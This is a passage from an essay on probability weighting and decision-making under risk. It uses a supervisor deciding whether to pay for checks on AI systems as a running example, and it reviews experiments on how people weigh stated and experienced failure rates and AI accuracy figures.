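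A larger set of experiments supports the critics. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 people to choose between pairs of options, some risky and some riskless. One experiment copied Oprea's display, with tickets in place of boxes. By design, someone who cared only about the average payoff would take the safer option half the time. Subjects who made no comprehension errors took it 81 per cent of the time when there was a real risk and 49 per cent when there wasn't. In another experiment, subjects who mistook a riskless task for a risky one chose the "safe" option in 71 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent for the others. Most of the resemblance between risky and riskless choices seems to come from people who thought the riskless tasks were risky.

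These choices involved gains with chances of 10 to 90 per cent, so they show ordinary caution more than the overweighting of rare losses. But they weaken the general inference that an error in a riskless task implies an error in a risky one. Bernheim and colleagues also give some reason to doubt that low confidence is a sign of error. When they asked subjects why they weren't fully confident in a risky choice, the top-ranked reasons implied a poor decision in only 38 per cent of cases. Some subjects meant only that the gamble might not pay off.

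### The argument that overweighting is irrational

Kahneman and Tversky never presented their theory as a guide to good decisions. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, points out that they expected decision weights to have "normatively unacceptable consequences", and that they based the theory on general principles of perception. He therefore sees complexity as one explanation of probability weighting and not as a replacement for it. But an explanation in terms of perception still doesn't show what is wrong with the choice. For System A, the case against the supervisor has four premises:

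1. The supervisor believes that System A fails once in 1,000 runs.
2. An uncaught failure is as bad as losing $2,000, with everything the supervisor cares about included.
3. A rational person multiplies the value of each outcome by its believed probability and picks the option with the best total.
4. The supervisor pays $5 for a check that would prevent the loss.

Skipping the check has an expected cost of $2, so by the third premise the supervisor should skip it, and paying the $5 is irrational.

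The conclusion follows from the premises, and anyone can observe that the fourth is true, so a defender of the supervisor has to reject one of the other three. Dread and blame are reasons to reject the second premise, because they make the failure worse than its dollar cost. The argument depends most on the third premise, since without it the supervisor's beliefs and values don't determine what to do.

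One argument for the third premise is that people who break it can't stick to their own plans. In the 1979 questions, most people preferred a sure 3,000 pounds to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but switched to the larger prize when both chances were divided by four. Suppose someone with both preferences enters a draw that gives them a one-in-four chance of being offered the first choice. Before the draw, they plan to take the gamble, because they prefer a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. If they win the draw, they prefer the sure 3,000 and abandon the plan. They have learned only that they won, which they had already allowed for in the plan.

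### Extra weight for the worst outcome

The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects the third premise. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that two rational people can agree on every probability and every value and still disagree about a gamble. One may care more about how badly things could turn out, the other about how well. Expected utility has room only for the average, and Buchak sees no reason why rationality should require everyone to make that particular trade-off. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a function *r* for it. With two possible outcomes, a gamble is worth

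u(worst) + *r*(probability of the better outcome) × [u(better) − u(worst)].

If *r*(*q*) = *q*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*q*) = *q*², the person values a gamble at the average result of trying it twice independently and keeping the worse outcome. If *r*(*q*) = *q*³, they value it at the average result of trying it three times and keeping the worst. In all three cases, the supervisor believes System A has a one in 1,000 chance of failing. Under *q*², the possible failure counts as a $4 loss, and the supervisor skips the check. Under *q*³, it counts as about $6, so checking is rational by Buchak's standard.

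This doesn't justify the whole weighting curve. To match the weight of 0.0084 that Tversky and Kahneman's median implies for System A, the exponent would have to be about 8.4. A supervisor with that exponent would give a 50 per cent chance of a loss a weight of 0.997, whereas the median student gave it 0.45. The formal conditions on *r* allow a curve that overweights rare losses and underweights likely ones, but someone who underweights likely losses can't claim to be guarding against the worst outcome.

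Repetition causes a more practical difficulty. Over 10,000 runs of System A, checking every run costs $50,000, while skipping every check costs $20,000 on average. If failures are independent, skipping costs more than checking only if there are more than 25 failures, and the chance of that is less than one in 50,000. The cautious supervisor with the cube rule would check a single run but, faced with all 10,000 at once, would value skipping at the worst of three totals, or about $25,000, and would skip. A risk-averse supervisor who will be doing this job for years should therefore consider the runs together rather than one at a time. Buchak's defence is strongest where losses don't average out over many runs, as when one fault would hit every run on the same day or a single failure would close the company.

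### Doubting the stated rate

A supervisor can also accept the third premise and reject the first. Suppose the brochure for System A reports one failure in 1,000 test runs. The supervisor has used similar systems on the same site and has seen three failures in 300 runs. If a run of a similar system is as informative as a run of this one, the supervisor can pool the two records:

(3 + 1) / (300 + 1,000) = 4/1,300, or about 0.31 per cent.

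The expected loss is now about $6.15, so the $5 check is worth making. Statisticians would describe the three failures in 300 runs as a beta prior and get the same number. The supervisor's belief differs from the brochure's figure, but the decision weight isn't distorted.

Pooling looks just like overweighting to an outsider who assumes that supervisors believe the brochure. It raises stated failure rates below the supervisor's prior rate of 1 per cent and lowers those above it. If the brochure had reported 100 failures in 1,000 runs, for example, pooling would lower the estimate from 10 per cent to 7.9. The weighting curve also raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, but it has a different crossing point.

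Doubt about the stated failure rate should shrink as the evidence improves. If the vendor had found ten failures in 10,000 runs, the stated rate would be the same, but the pooled estimate would be 13/10,300, or 0.13 per cent. The expected loss would then be about $2.50, and the supervisor should stop checking. A supervisor who keeps checking needs another reason, such as that the vendor tested the system on easier cases than those on site. Without one, the supervisor is overweighting a small probability, even if they describe this as not trusting the number.

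### Ignoring very small chances

Some philosophers err in the other direction, holding that a rational person may ignore a small enough probability. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714 to resolve a puzzle about a game with an infinite expected payoff. Bradley Monton defended a version in 2019, in which a person treats every probability below some threshold as zero and then maximises expected utility as usual. The rule is attractive because without a threshold, a terrible enough outcome could determine any decision, however unlikely it was. A supervisor who took every one-in-a-trillion catastrophe seriously might never let a machine run. Under Monton's rule, bidding nothing in the insurance experiments would be rational for people whose threshold was above 1 per cent.

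The main objection is that the size of a probability depends on how one divides up the events. With a threshold of one in 500, the supervisor ignores the chance that System A fails on any single run. But over 1,000 runs the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent, so the supervisor has ignored a failure that is more likely than not. Dividing by cause has the same effect. If System B's 1 per cent failure rate comes from ten faults with a 0.1 per cent chance each, a supervisor who considers one fault at a time will ignore all ten.

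The obvious fix is to apply the threshold to a whole policy instead of a single run, but the supervisor then has to decide whether to count a shift, a career, or every site that uses the same machine. Each choice gives a different answer, and the rule doesn't specify which is right. Ignoring a rare event can also mean accepting an enormous expected loss. The one-in-a-million disaster that Lieder and colleagues describe has an expected loss of about 1,000 units, while taking the risk gains at most one unit. It makes sense to give little thought to risks with a small expected loss, but an improbable event can still have a large one.

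### Telling a mistake from a preference or a doubt

A supervisor may check System A because of a mistake, a preference or a doubt, and the choice alone doesn't show which. Bernheim and colleagues suggest a way to start finding out. They had subjects list every possible payment and its chance in a table for each option. For risky choices, subjects got 11 per cent of the tables wrong. Those who filled them in correctly chose the safe option in 75 per cent of the simple choices, slightly more often than the others, so ignorance of the odds doesn't account for their caution. A supervisor could fill in a similar table for "check" and "skip", using the failure rate they expect on their own site.

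The answers to a few further questions would then separate the cases:

| Question | Mistake | Preference | Reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failure rate do you expect here? | One in 1,000 | One in 1,000 | Higher, with a reason |
| Would you still check if a large test in similar conditions confirmed the rate? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would you pay $5 to avoid a certain $2 charge, laid out in boxes? | Perhaps | No | No |
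| Would you still check after seeing the totals for 10,000 runs? | No, and regrets having done so | Perhaps, and can say what the extra money buys | Yes, if the doubt remains |

No single answer is decisive. A supervisor might refuse the $5 deal and still have overweighted System A through inattention. One who stops checking after seeing the totals may have had a sincere preference about single runs. Bernheim and colleagues found that tables like theirs miss a good many errors in riskless tasks, where the right answer is known. But they consider it worse to treat a sound choice as an error than to overlook an error, because the finding may be used to overrule someone. They doubt that any evidence could prove a supervisor's aim wrong if the supervisor has the chances and costs right, has seen the totals and still wants to check.

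An employer doesn't have to pay for extra checks that only relieve a supervisor's dread or fear of blame. It can tell the supervisor to stop making them, or it can stop blaming people for failures that weren't worth preventing. Better information won't resolve this dispute, because it is about whose values count. A doubtful supervisor needs the test records, and may be right to keep checking until they arrive. Only the mistaken supervisor has a distorted weight to correct, and applying the same correction to a supervisor with good reasons for doubt would make their decisions worse.

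## How people weigh a stated accuracy figure

The evidence for the weighting curve comes mostly from gambles for money. A supervisor, by contrast, reads that a system is "99 per cent accurate" and decides whether to use its output. If people treat that figure like a 99 per cent chance of winning a prize, we would expect them to rely too little on good systems and too much on bad ones, because the curve gives too much weight to small chances of either failure or success.

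### Overusing bad assistance and underusing good

*Probability Weighting in Interactive Decisions* (Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues, 2022) makes this prediction for interfaces that offer suggestions or alter the user's input to match what the user seems to intend. For example, someone typing on a phone can look at the suggested words above the keyboard or keep typing. Looking takes time and helps only if the right word is there.

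Suppose that looking at a list of suggested words takes 0.3 seconds and that finding the right word there saves 2 seconds. Looking is then worthwhile if the list includes the right word more than 15 per cent of the time. If the list includes it only 10 per cent of the time, looking saves 0.2 seconds on average, for a net loss of 0.1 seconds. But a user who gives the 10 per cent chance a weight of 0.156 will still look, because they value the expected saving at 0.31 seconds.

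Now suppose the interface suggests whole phrases, which take 1.7 seconds to read and still save 2 seconds when they are right. They are worth reading if they are right more than 85 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, reading them gains 0.1 seconds on average. A user who gives the 90 per cent chance a weight of 0.812 values the saving at only 1.62 seconds, and ignores them. (Both weights come from Tversky and Kahneman's formula with γ set at 0.75, which makes the curve slightly straighter than either of their medians does.)

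In both examples the accuracy is within five percentage points of the break-even point. If looking took almost no time or effort, the same user would correctly look at good and bad suggestions alike. The curve therefore predicts mistakes only in fairly close decisions, where each mistake matters little, although someone who types all day makes many such decisions.

Cockburn and colleagues tested the prediction by reanalysing data from an earlier study, and found that users were biased in the predicted directions. Suwanaposee (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Perceptual Distortions in Human-Computer Interaction*, then designed an experiment to test it. Participants typed with five suggestion systems, each with a different probability of showing the word they needed whenever the suggestions changed. Suwanaposee recorded whether they examined or ignored the suggestions, and modelled the costs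 and benefits of examining them to determine how much use was too much. Participants again overused the suggestions at low accuracy and underused them at high accuracy.

The new experiment makes it less likely that the first result was an accident of one dataset, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. This is because a user who looks at the suggestions every other word out of habit, whatever their accuracy, will also overuse the bad ones and underuse the good ones. People who type with a system also see how often it is right, so their choices may reflect that experience as well as any figure they have read.

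Factors other than accuracy also affect these decisions. In *To Use or Not to Use*, Qiao, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025) had 508 people complete "paint by numbers" tasks, either by themselves or with a simulated generative AI tool, and varied the tool's error rate and response time. The researchers point to impatience as well as overreliance, and impatience has little to do with how people weight an error rate.

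### The curve applied to an accuracy figure

The same arithmetic applies when a supervisor has read an AI's accuracy as a number. For instance, an 80 per cent chance of a prize can be reframed as following an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time and winning the prize if it is right.

In the table, the person wins $100 if the AI is correct. γ is again 0.75, which is an assumed value and not a measurement of how people treat AI systems. Value is also assumed to be linear in money.

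| Stated accuracy | Weight on a correct result | Average winnings | Treated as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.961 | $99 | $96 |
| 90% | 0.812 | $90 | $81 |
| 50% | 0.472 | $50 | $47 |
| 10% | 0.156 | $10 | $16 |

Someone with this curve would choose a certain $97 over following the 99 per cent accurate AI, giving up $2 on average. The same person would pay $15 to follow the 10 per cent accurate one, losing $5 on average. The curve crosses the diagonal at about 40 per cent, so this person would undervalue any system described as more accurate than that and overvalue any described as less accurate.

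The 99 per cent accurate system fails as often as System B in the running example, so a supervisor who undervalues its accuracy in this way also overweights its failures.

### "Correct 80 per cent" and "incorrect 20 per cent"

A developer can describe the same system as correct 80 per cent of the time or incorrect 20 per cent of the time. According to prospect theory, the wording can affect how a reader judges the system, because it may lead them to think of a correct answer as a gain or a wrong answer as a loss.

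Suppose $100 depends on the answer, and γ is 0.75 for both gains and losses. A reader who thinks of an 80 per cent chance of winning $100 gives it a weight of 0.706, so following the AI seems worth about $71. A reader who thinks of already having the $100, with a 20 per cent chance of losing it, gives the loss a weight of 0.250, so the risk seems like a loss of $25 and leaves $75. Probability weighting alone therefore makes the system seem slightly better when the developer states its error rate rather than its accuracy.

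Loss aversion has the opposite effect. If the reader counts losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, the weighted loss of $25 feels as bad as forgoing a gain of $56. A preference for the AI described as "correct 80 per cent" would therefore not be evidence of probability weighting. It would have to come from loss aversion or something simpler, such as the good impression the word "correct" makes.

The wording matters at high accuracy too. For a 99 per cent accurate system, a reader who thinks in gains gives failure the weight left over from success, 0.0385, while a reader who thinks in losses gives it 0.0306. If a failure costs $2,000, these weights make it count as $77 and $61, both far above the expected loss of $20. The reader therefore overweights failure under either wording, but more strongly when thinking in gains.

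### Relabelled lotteries

These calculations assume that people treat an AI's accuracy like the odds in a gamble. Rewriting the classic gambles as questions about an AI would be a weak test of that assumption, because a participant who is given the probabilities and payments can ignore the AI and answer the question as a lottery. By contrast, a doctor looking at a scan has other information about the case and no table of payments.

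Some evidence suggests that the setting changes the curve. In *Taking precautions is not the same as choosing gambles*, Kusev, Ayton and colleagues (2006) ran four experiments in which people decided whether to take a precaution of known cost against a described risk, much as the supervisor decides whether to run a check. Both the weighting function and the value function differed from those that fit gambles, and people overweighted moderate and high probabilities, which the usual curve underweights.

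This matters most for poor systems, such as one that fails 90 per cent of the time. If supervisors weigh that figure as they would the odds of a gamble, they underweight the chance of failure and may rely on the system too much, as Cockburn and colleagues predict. If they treat a check as a precaution, they may overweight the chance of failure and check more readily than they should. The typing experiments favour the first prediction, but a person looking for a suggested word hopes for a small gain, whereas a supervisor guards against a loss.

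### Doubt about the figure

People may also doubt the number they are given. Someone who reads "99 per cent accurate" may suspect exaggeration, and someone who reads "10 per cent accurate" may doubt that anyone would offer such a bad system. Both would then act on a figure closer to the middle. As with System A's brochure, this shift would come from their beliefs rather than their decision weights.

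Doubt can imitate the curve closely. Imagine a person who expects an AI to be right 69 per cent of the time, and who forms a belief by giving the stated figure 90.5 per cent of the say and this prior expectation the rest:

0.905 × 99% + 0.095 × 69% = 96.2%

0.905 × 10% + 0.095 × 69% = 15.6%.

These almost exactly match the weights that γ = 0.75 gives to the same two figures. The two explanations differ in the middle of the range, where the doubter would believe that a "50 per cent accurate" AI is right about 52 per cent of the time, while the curve gives 50 per cent a weight of 0.472. This difference is small, and it would change if the doubter had a different prior. An experimenter could distinguish the explanations more easily by varying the size of the test behind the stated figure, because a larger test should reduce doubt without changing the decision weight.

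Doubting an AI's numbers is often sensible. Many systems attach a confidence score to each recommendation, but recommendations marked "95 per cent" may be right only 80 per cent of the time. A user who took that score at face value would then rely on the system too much, even with no distortion in the decision weight. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, compares how well-calibrated and miscalibrated scores affect how much people rely on an AI and how accurate their decisions are.

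*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) surveys economic experiments on AI from 2020 to 2026 and finds that people both underuse beneficial systems and rely too much on deficient ones. Irlenbusch attributes the underuse to opacity, concerns about autonomy and distrust of institutions. The pattern that Cockburn and colleagues predicted can therefore have several causes, so observing it does not by itself show that people weight probabilities.

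### When the alternative is one's own judgement

The classic gambles often include a sure amount. Supervisors seldom have a sure option, because a person who rejects an AI's answer has to supply another one, which may also be wrong, and this changes what the weighting curve predicts.

Suppose an AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the supervisor is right 95 per cent of the time, and a wrong answer costs $2,000 whoever gives it. The AI's answer is the better choice, and it remains so after weighting for any γ in the usual range, because the weighting curve always rises and so gives the larger probability the larger weight. Probability weighting can make a supervisor pay too much or too little for an improvement in accuracy, but by itself it can't make them prefer the less accurate of two sources when everything else is equal.

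The exception is a supervisor who applies the curve to only one source. If they give the AI's stated 99 per cent a weight of 0.961 but take their own estimated 97 per cent at face value, they will override the AI even though it is the better source. People may well treat a printed number differently from their sense of their own competence, but we can't tell that from a curve fitted only to stated probabilities.

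*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond when an AI disagrees with them. Participants read transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and only one is honest. They earned money for picking the honest one. They first guessed on five transcripts alone, then saw the AI's guess for each and could switch. The AI's guesses came from GPT-4, and the researchers selected transcripts to create three AI advisors that were right 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. The researchers told only some participants the advisor's accuracy.

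Participants who didn't know that their advisor was only 20 per cent accurate followed it often enough to do worse than they had done alone. Those who knew its accuracy relied on it less and avoided the drop. Knowing the accuracy also reduced reliance on the 40 per cent advisor, but made little difference with the 60 per cent advisor, which improved people's results either way.

Comparisons between advisors are risky because each advisor came with different transcripts, and participants working alone did worse than chance on the worst advisor's set. The comparison between informed and uninformed participants is sounder because both groups read the same transcripts. Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked people how good they expected the AI to be, and concluded that inflated expectations accounted for all of the undue reliance on the weaker advisors. On that account, the stated accuracy corrected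 participants' overestimate of the AI.

We can't learn much about decision weights from the experiment, because the prize was the same whichever guess was right. But it does show that a stated accuracy figure can reduce the overuse of bad assistance. Even someone who treats 20 per cent as 25 is better off than someone who has no figure and assumes the AI is right more than half the time.

Averages in such studies may also hide large differences between people. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe an experiment by von Schenk and others in which people could consult a lie-detection algorithm. The algorithm was 67 per cent accurate, but participants did not know this. Only a minority consulted it, and they almost always followed its predictions. If some people in a group ignored every system and the rest obeyed every system, the group would, on average, underuse good systems and overuse bad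 ones, even if nobody in it had a weighting curve of the usual shape.

### Loss aversion

Two other parts of prospect theory can lead people to reject a good system even when they weight probabilities correctly. One is loss aversion. *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, published in *Management Science*, studies how it affects people's willingness to delegate decisions. In *Loss Aversion and Preferences in Interaction*, Quinn and Cockburn (2020) consider what it implies for the design of interfaces whose assistance usually helps but occasionally fails.

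Suppose someone can do a task themselves or delegate it to an AI that is 90 per cent accurate. Delegating saves $10 if the AI gets it right and costs $40 if it gets it wrong, so the average gain is 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $40 = $5. The table shows the value of delegating with loss aversion of 2.25, with the probability weights for γ = 0.75, and with both.

| | Value of the possible gain | Value of the possible loss | Total |
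|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $9.00 | −$4.00 | $5.00 |
| Weighting only | $8.12 | −$6.25 | $1.87 |
| Loss aversion only | $9.00 | −$9.00 | $0.00 |
| Both | $8.12 | −$14.06 | −$5.94 |

Weighting alone makes delegation less attractive but still worth doing, and loss aversion alone leaves the person indifferent. Only the two together produce a clear refusal. An experimenter who attributed the whole refusal to weighting would estimate too low a γ.

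Loss aversion and probability weighting are easier to tell apart when a system is inaccurate. Loss aversion makes people more reluctant to delegate to any system that could leave them worse off, however accurate it is, whereas weighting makes them more willing to use a system that seldom succeeds. The overuse of inaccurate suggestions in the typing experiments is therefore better evidence for weighting than the underuse of accurate ones, which loss aversion could also explain.

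### Diminishing sensitivity to error

Errors can also vary in size. A forecast of next month's sales is almost never exactly right, so its quality depends on how far off it tends to be. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) argue that people reject algorithms in uncertain domains because they have diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error, meaning that an increase in error from zero to one unit bothers them more than an increase from eight to nine.

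This could favour the worse forecaster. Suppose the displeasure an error causes equals the square root of its size. An algorithm that is off by four units every time causes a displeasure of 2. A human expert is exactly right half the time and off by nine units the other half. The expert's average error is 4.5 units, which is worse than the algorithm's, but the average displeasure is only 1.5. A manager who feels this way picks the expert even though they know all the probabilities and weight them correctly.

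In less predictable domains, even the best algorithm comes close to the exact answer less often, so a manager like this one will be more drawn to a forecaster who is sometimes exactly right. The manager already judges the probabilities correctly, so displaying them more accurately would not change the manager's mind, but showing what each extra unit of error costs the business might. If nine units of error cost nine times as much as one, the manager can see that the expert's occasional perfect forecasts don't make up for the large misses. If the cost levels off after the first few units, the manager was right to prefer the expert.

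## How people weigh failure rates learned from experience

A supervisor who has worked with a system for months remembers how its runs turned out but may never have seen its failure rate written down. People who learn about a rare event by watching outcomes tend to underweight it, choosing as if it were less likely than it is. Psychologists call the difference between these choices and those made from stated probabilities the description-experience gap.

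*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a childhood vaccine. Parents who look up its side effects read that up to one child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about one in 14,000 has a seizure. Their doctor can read the same figures but also remembers many vaccinations, nearly all of them uneventful. So the parents and the doctor may disagree about whether to vaccinate, even though they accept the same statistics.

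### The same gambles, read and experienced

Barron and Erev (2003), in *Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions*, had people choose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. In one problem, one button always paid 3 points, and the other paid 4 points 80 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise. People could learn this only from the payoff of the button they had just pressed. They pressed the risky button 63 per cent of the time. When Kahneman and Tversky described essentially the same choice in words, only 20 per cent of respondents took the gamble.

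Unlike Kahneman and Tversky's participants, Barron and Erev's learned from experience and chose many times. To separate these two differences, Hertwig and colleagues gave six of the problems to 100 students in Haifa. Half read the odds. The other half could press the buttons as often as they liked without winning or losing anything, and then made one choice for real money.

The table shows how many students took each gamble. The last column gives the share of choices that went to the same gamble in Barron and Erev's experiment. These shares come from summaries in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) and a *Note* on the original paper (Blavatskyy, 2003).

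| Gamble | Alternative | After reading the odds | After sampling | Over 400 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 3 for sure | 36% | 72% | 60% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing 3 for sure | 72% | 44% | 40% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Winning 3 for sure | 36% | 88% | 63% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Winning 3 for sure | 48% | 20% | 27% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% | 51% |
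| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% | 30% |

The first row is closest to a supervisor's choice because it compares a small certain loss with a rare large one. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points, yet twice as many students took it after sampling as after reading. The other rows fit the same explanation, since people who sampled were less attracted by a rare win and less put off by a rare disappointment. The difference between reading and sampling was statistically significant in every row except the fifth. However, the stakes were low, as losing 32 points cost a student 64 cents.

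### The size of the gap

The two groups of students in Haifa differed by 36 percentage points on average, but later studies found a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people from studies that let people sample before choosing. The gap was 9.7 points when measured by how often people chose as if they discounted the rare event. By another measure, cumulative prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates predicted choices correctly 13.4 points less often for people who had sampled. Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference.

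The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe. When both options were risky, it nearly disappeared on the first measure and shrank on the second. The way a supervisor learned an AI's failure rate may therefore matter much less if the alternative is their own fallible judgement, which is also risky, than if they can pay $5 for a check that always works.

The gap also grew as the event became rarer, but only when one option was safe. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, put it at 13.3 points for probabilities of 5 per cent or less. In experiments like Barron and Erev's, where every button press affects the payoff, the gap they report is 22.7 points when one option is safe. Supervisors learn in much the same way, because each run they leave unchecked has real consequences.

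### When people know the odds and then see outcomes

Many supervisors have both a stated failure rate and their own experience. Erev (2024), in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, describes an experiment that combined the two. On each of 25 trials, people chose between a sure loss of 1 shekel and a one-in-20 chance of losing 20 shekels, knowing the odds. They saw no results for the first five trials. From the sixth on, they saw after every choice how both options had turned out.

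Before they saw any results, people chose the sure loss 51 per cent of the time. After five trials with feedback, they chose the gamble 65 per cent of the time, up from 49 per cent. Erev calls this a reversal, which slightly overstates the change because people were almost evenly split at first. The two options had the same average loss, and the odds hadn't changed. Any five trials have a 77 per cent chance of passing without the large loss, so most people had probably seen the gamble do better than the sure loss every time.

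A supervisor who at first checks System B because of the failure rate in its brochure might likewise stop after a few uneventful days, even though the rate would still be correct and the supervisor might still be able to quote it.

### Reliance on small samples

The students in Haifa could sample for as long as they liked, but the median student stopped after 15 draws, about seven from each button. A one-in-ten event has a 48 per cent chance of not appearing in seven draws. When the choice was between a rare win of 32 points and a sure 3, 18 of the 25 students never saw the 32. When the gamble instead carried a rare loss of 32, all twelve students who saw the loss less often than its probability implied took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

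A small sample is more likely to contain too few rare events than too many. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a box in which one draw in ten is the rare event, so each person should see it twice on average. Of these people, 285 will see it twice, 323 more often, and 392 once or never. The average is still two, because some people see the event four or five times and nobody can see it fewer than zero times. Small samples therefore don't make the group too optimistic on average, but more people underestimate the risk than overestimate it, which matters when each person has to choose one option or the other.

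The same problem can affect a supervisor who has watched thousands of runs, if they judge the system by the few that come to mind. In the simplest version of this idea, the supervisor recalls *k* past runs, works out the average loss in them, and checks the next run if that average is higher than the cost of a check. Erev gives the condition under which most such samples contain no failure:

(1 − *p*)^*k* > 0.5, or equivalently *k* < ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*).

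Most samples of 13 or fewer will not include a one-in-20 event. System B fails once in 100 runs, so most samples of 68 or fewer runs contain no failure. For System A, the same is true of samples of up to 692 runs. Erev reports that models which assume people rely on small samples did best in a series of choice-prediction competitions that he and his colleagues ran.

People may also give recent outcomes more weight than older ones, which shrinks the effective sample further. In the Haifa experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75 per cent of final choices and the first half only 59 per cent. But later research is mixed. Of 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, ten found a recency effect, nine found none, and two found that earlier draws counted for more.

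### System B after ten sound runs

Suppose a supervisor judges System B by its last ten runs, and learns how each run turned out whether or not they checked it. A check costs $5 and an uncaught failure costs $2,000. The chance that ten runs include no failure is

0.99^10 = 0.904.

About 90 per cent of the time, the supervisor remembers no failures in the ten runs, sees no reason to spend $5 on a check, and leaves the next run unchecked. The rest of the time, the supervisor remembers at least one failure, which brings the average remembered loss to at least $200 a run, and so checks the next run.

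Each skipped check on System B wastes $15 on average, so skipping 90.4 per cent of them wastes about $13.57 a run.

The same habit is nearly harmless with System A. A set of ten runs has no failures 99 per cent of the time, and the supervisor is then right to skip the check. The occasional needless check after a failure wastes an average of about 3 cents a run. A supervisor could use this method on System A for years with good results, then lose a lot of money by using it on System B.

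Ten sound runs are only weak evidence of whether the supervisor has System A or System B. If the supervisor starts by thinking the two equally likely, ten sound runs should lower the probability of System B only from 50 to 48 per cent. The expected loss falls from $11 a run to about $10.60, which is still more than twice the cost of a check. On these figures, the supervisor should keep checking until 178 runs in a row have been sound.

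A longer memory helps with System B but has a price. The table shows how often a remembered stretch of runs contains no failure.

| Failure rate | Last 10 runs | Last 50 runs | Last 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (System A) | 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 1 in 100 (System B) | 90% | 61% | 5% |
| 1 in 20 | 60% | 8% | Almost never |
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 0.5% | Almost never |

If the supervisor remembers fewer than 400 runs, a single failure among them puts the remembered rate above the break-even rate of one in 400, so the supervisor checks whenever they remember a failure. With a memory of 300 runs, they leave System B unchecked only 5 per cent of the time, but they check System A needlessly 26 per cent of the time, which wastes about 78 cents a run.

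The figure of ten runs is an assumption. It is close to the number of times people sample each option in laboratory experiments, but a supervisor who has a good log, or who remembers a bad scare, may rely on a much longer record.

Blavatskyy suggests an even simpler rule that also fits Barron and Erev's results. Under this rule, people pick whichever option is more likely to give the better payoff on a single draw. It correctly predicts the more popular option in seven of the eight problems he examined. In the eighth, it predicts a tie, and people's choices split 49 to 51. Skipping the check on System B comes out $5 ahead in 99 runs out of 100, so this rule also predicts that the supervisor would leave it unchecked.

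However, a supervisor who followed Blavatskyy's rule would leave a system unchecked even if it failed 40 per cent of the time, because skipping the check would give the better result on most runs. A supervisor who remembered ten runs would almost always check that system. The Haifa results fit the second supervisor better. Students who had seen the large loss at least as often as expected took the gamble about half as often as those who had seen it less, even though the gamble usually still gave the better payoff.

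### Whether the gap is only sampling error

A supervisor who remembers ten sound runs and concludes that the system never fails has underestimated the failure rate. That belief may explain their choice without any unusual decision weight. Fox and Hadar (2006) made this objection to Hertwig and colleagues in *"Decisions from Experience" = Sampling Error + Prospect Theory*. As Barron and Ursino explain the objection, prospect theory can account for the choices in the Haifa experiment if its usual overweighting is applied to the frequencies people saw instead of the true probabilities.

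The objection is partly a matter of definition. Hertwig and Wulff say that people choose "as if" they underweight rare events, and they measure this against the true probability, not what each person saw. But the objection also predicts that the gap will disappear once people have seen a representative record.

Barron and Ursino tested this with 121 students in Boston. They first used a series of choices to find two gambles that each student considered equally good, such as a 10 per cent chance of $40 and a 90 per cent chance of some smaller sum. The student then chose between the two once more, with the smaller sum reduced by two cents. Some students read the odds again. Others drew every ball, one at a time, from two boxes of 100 balls each, with pencil and paper to keep a tally, so there was no sampling error. They still chose the long shot only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 56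 per cent for those who had read the odds.

This is good evidence that sampling error isn't the whole explanation, but it has two limits. The rare event was a win, whereas a supervisor worries about a rare loss. Also, all the students had found their point of indifference by reading odds, which is closer to one group's later task than to the other's.

Barron and Ursino also reanalysed Barron and Erev's data, keeping only the people who had seen the rare event about as often as its probability predicted. In the problem with a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, these people took the gamble 67 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the full group. Only eleven people remained, so the increase means little, but they still neglected the rare loss.

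Wulff and colleagues list eleven attempts to reduce or remove sampling error. The gap averaged 14.8 points and ranged from 3.5 to 26.1. Two of the smaller gaps, of 4.8 and 10 points, came from studies in which one group read exactly the frequencies that another group had drawn. Wulff and colleagues warn that this method can produce trivial choices. For example, if the person sampling never sees the win of 32, the reader chooses between nothing for sure and 3 for sure, and both people will pick the 3.

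They therefore looked for cases in their collection where the frequencies people sampled happened to be close to the true ones. The gap still appeared in five of the six problems with enough data. They concluded that small samples are the largest cause of the gap but not the only one. A complete log of past runs should therefore correct much of a supervisor's neglect, although some may remain.

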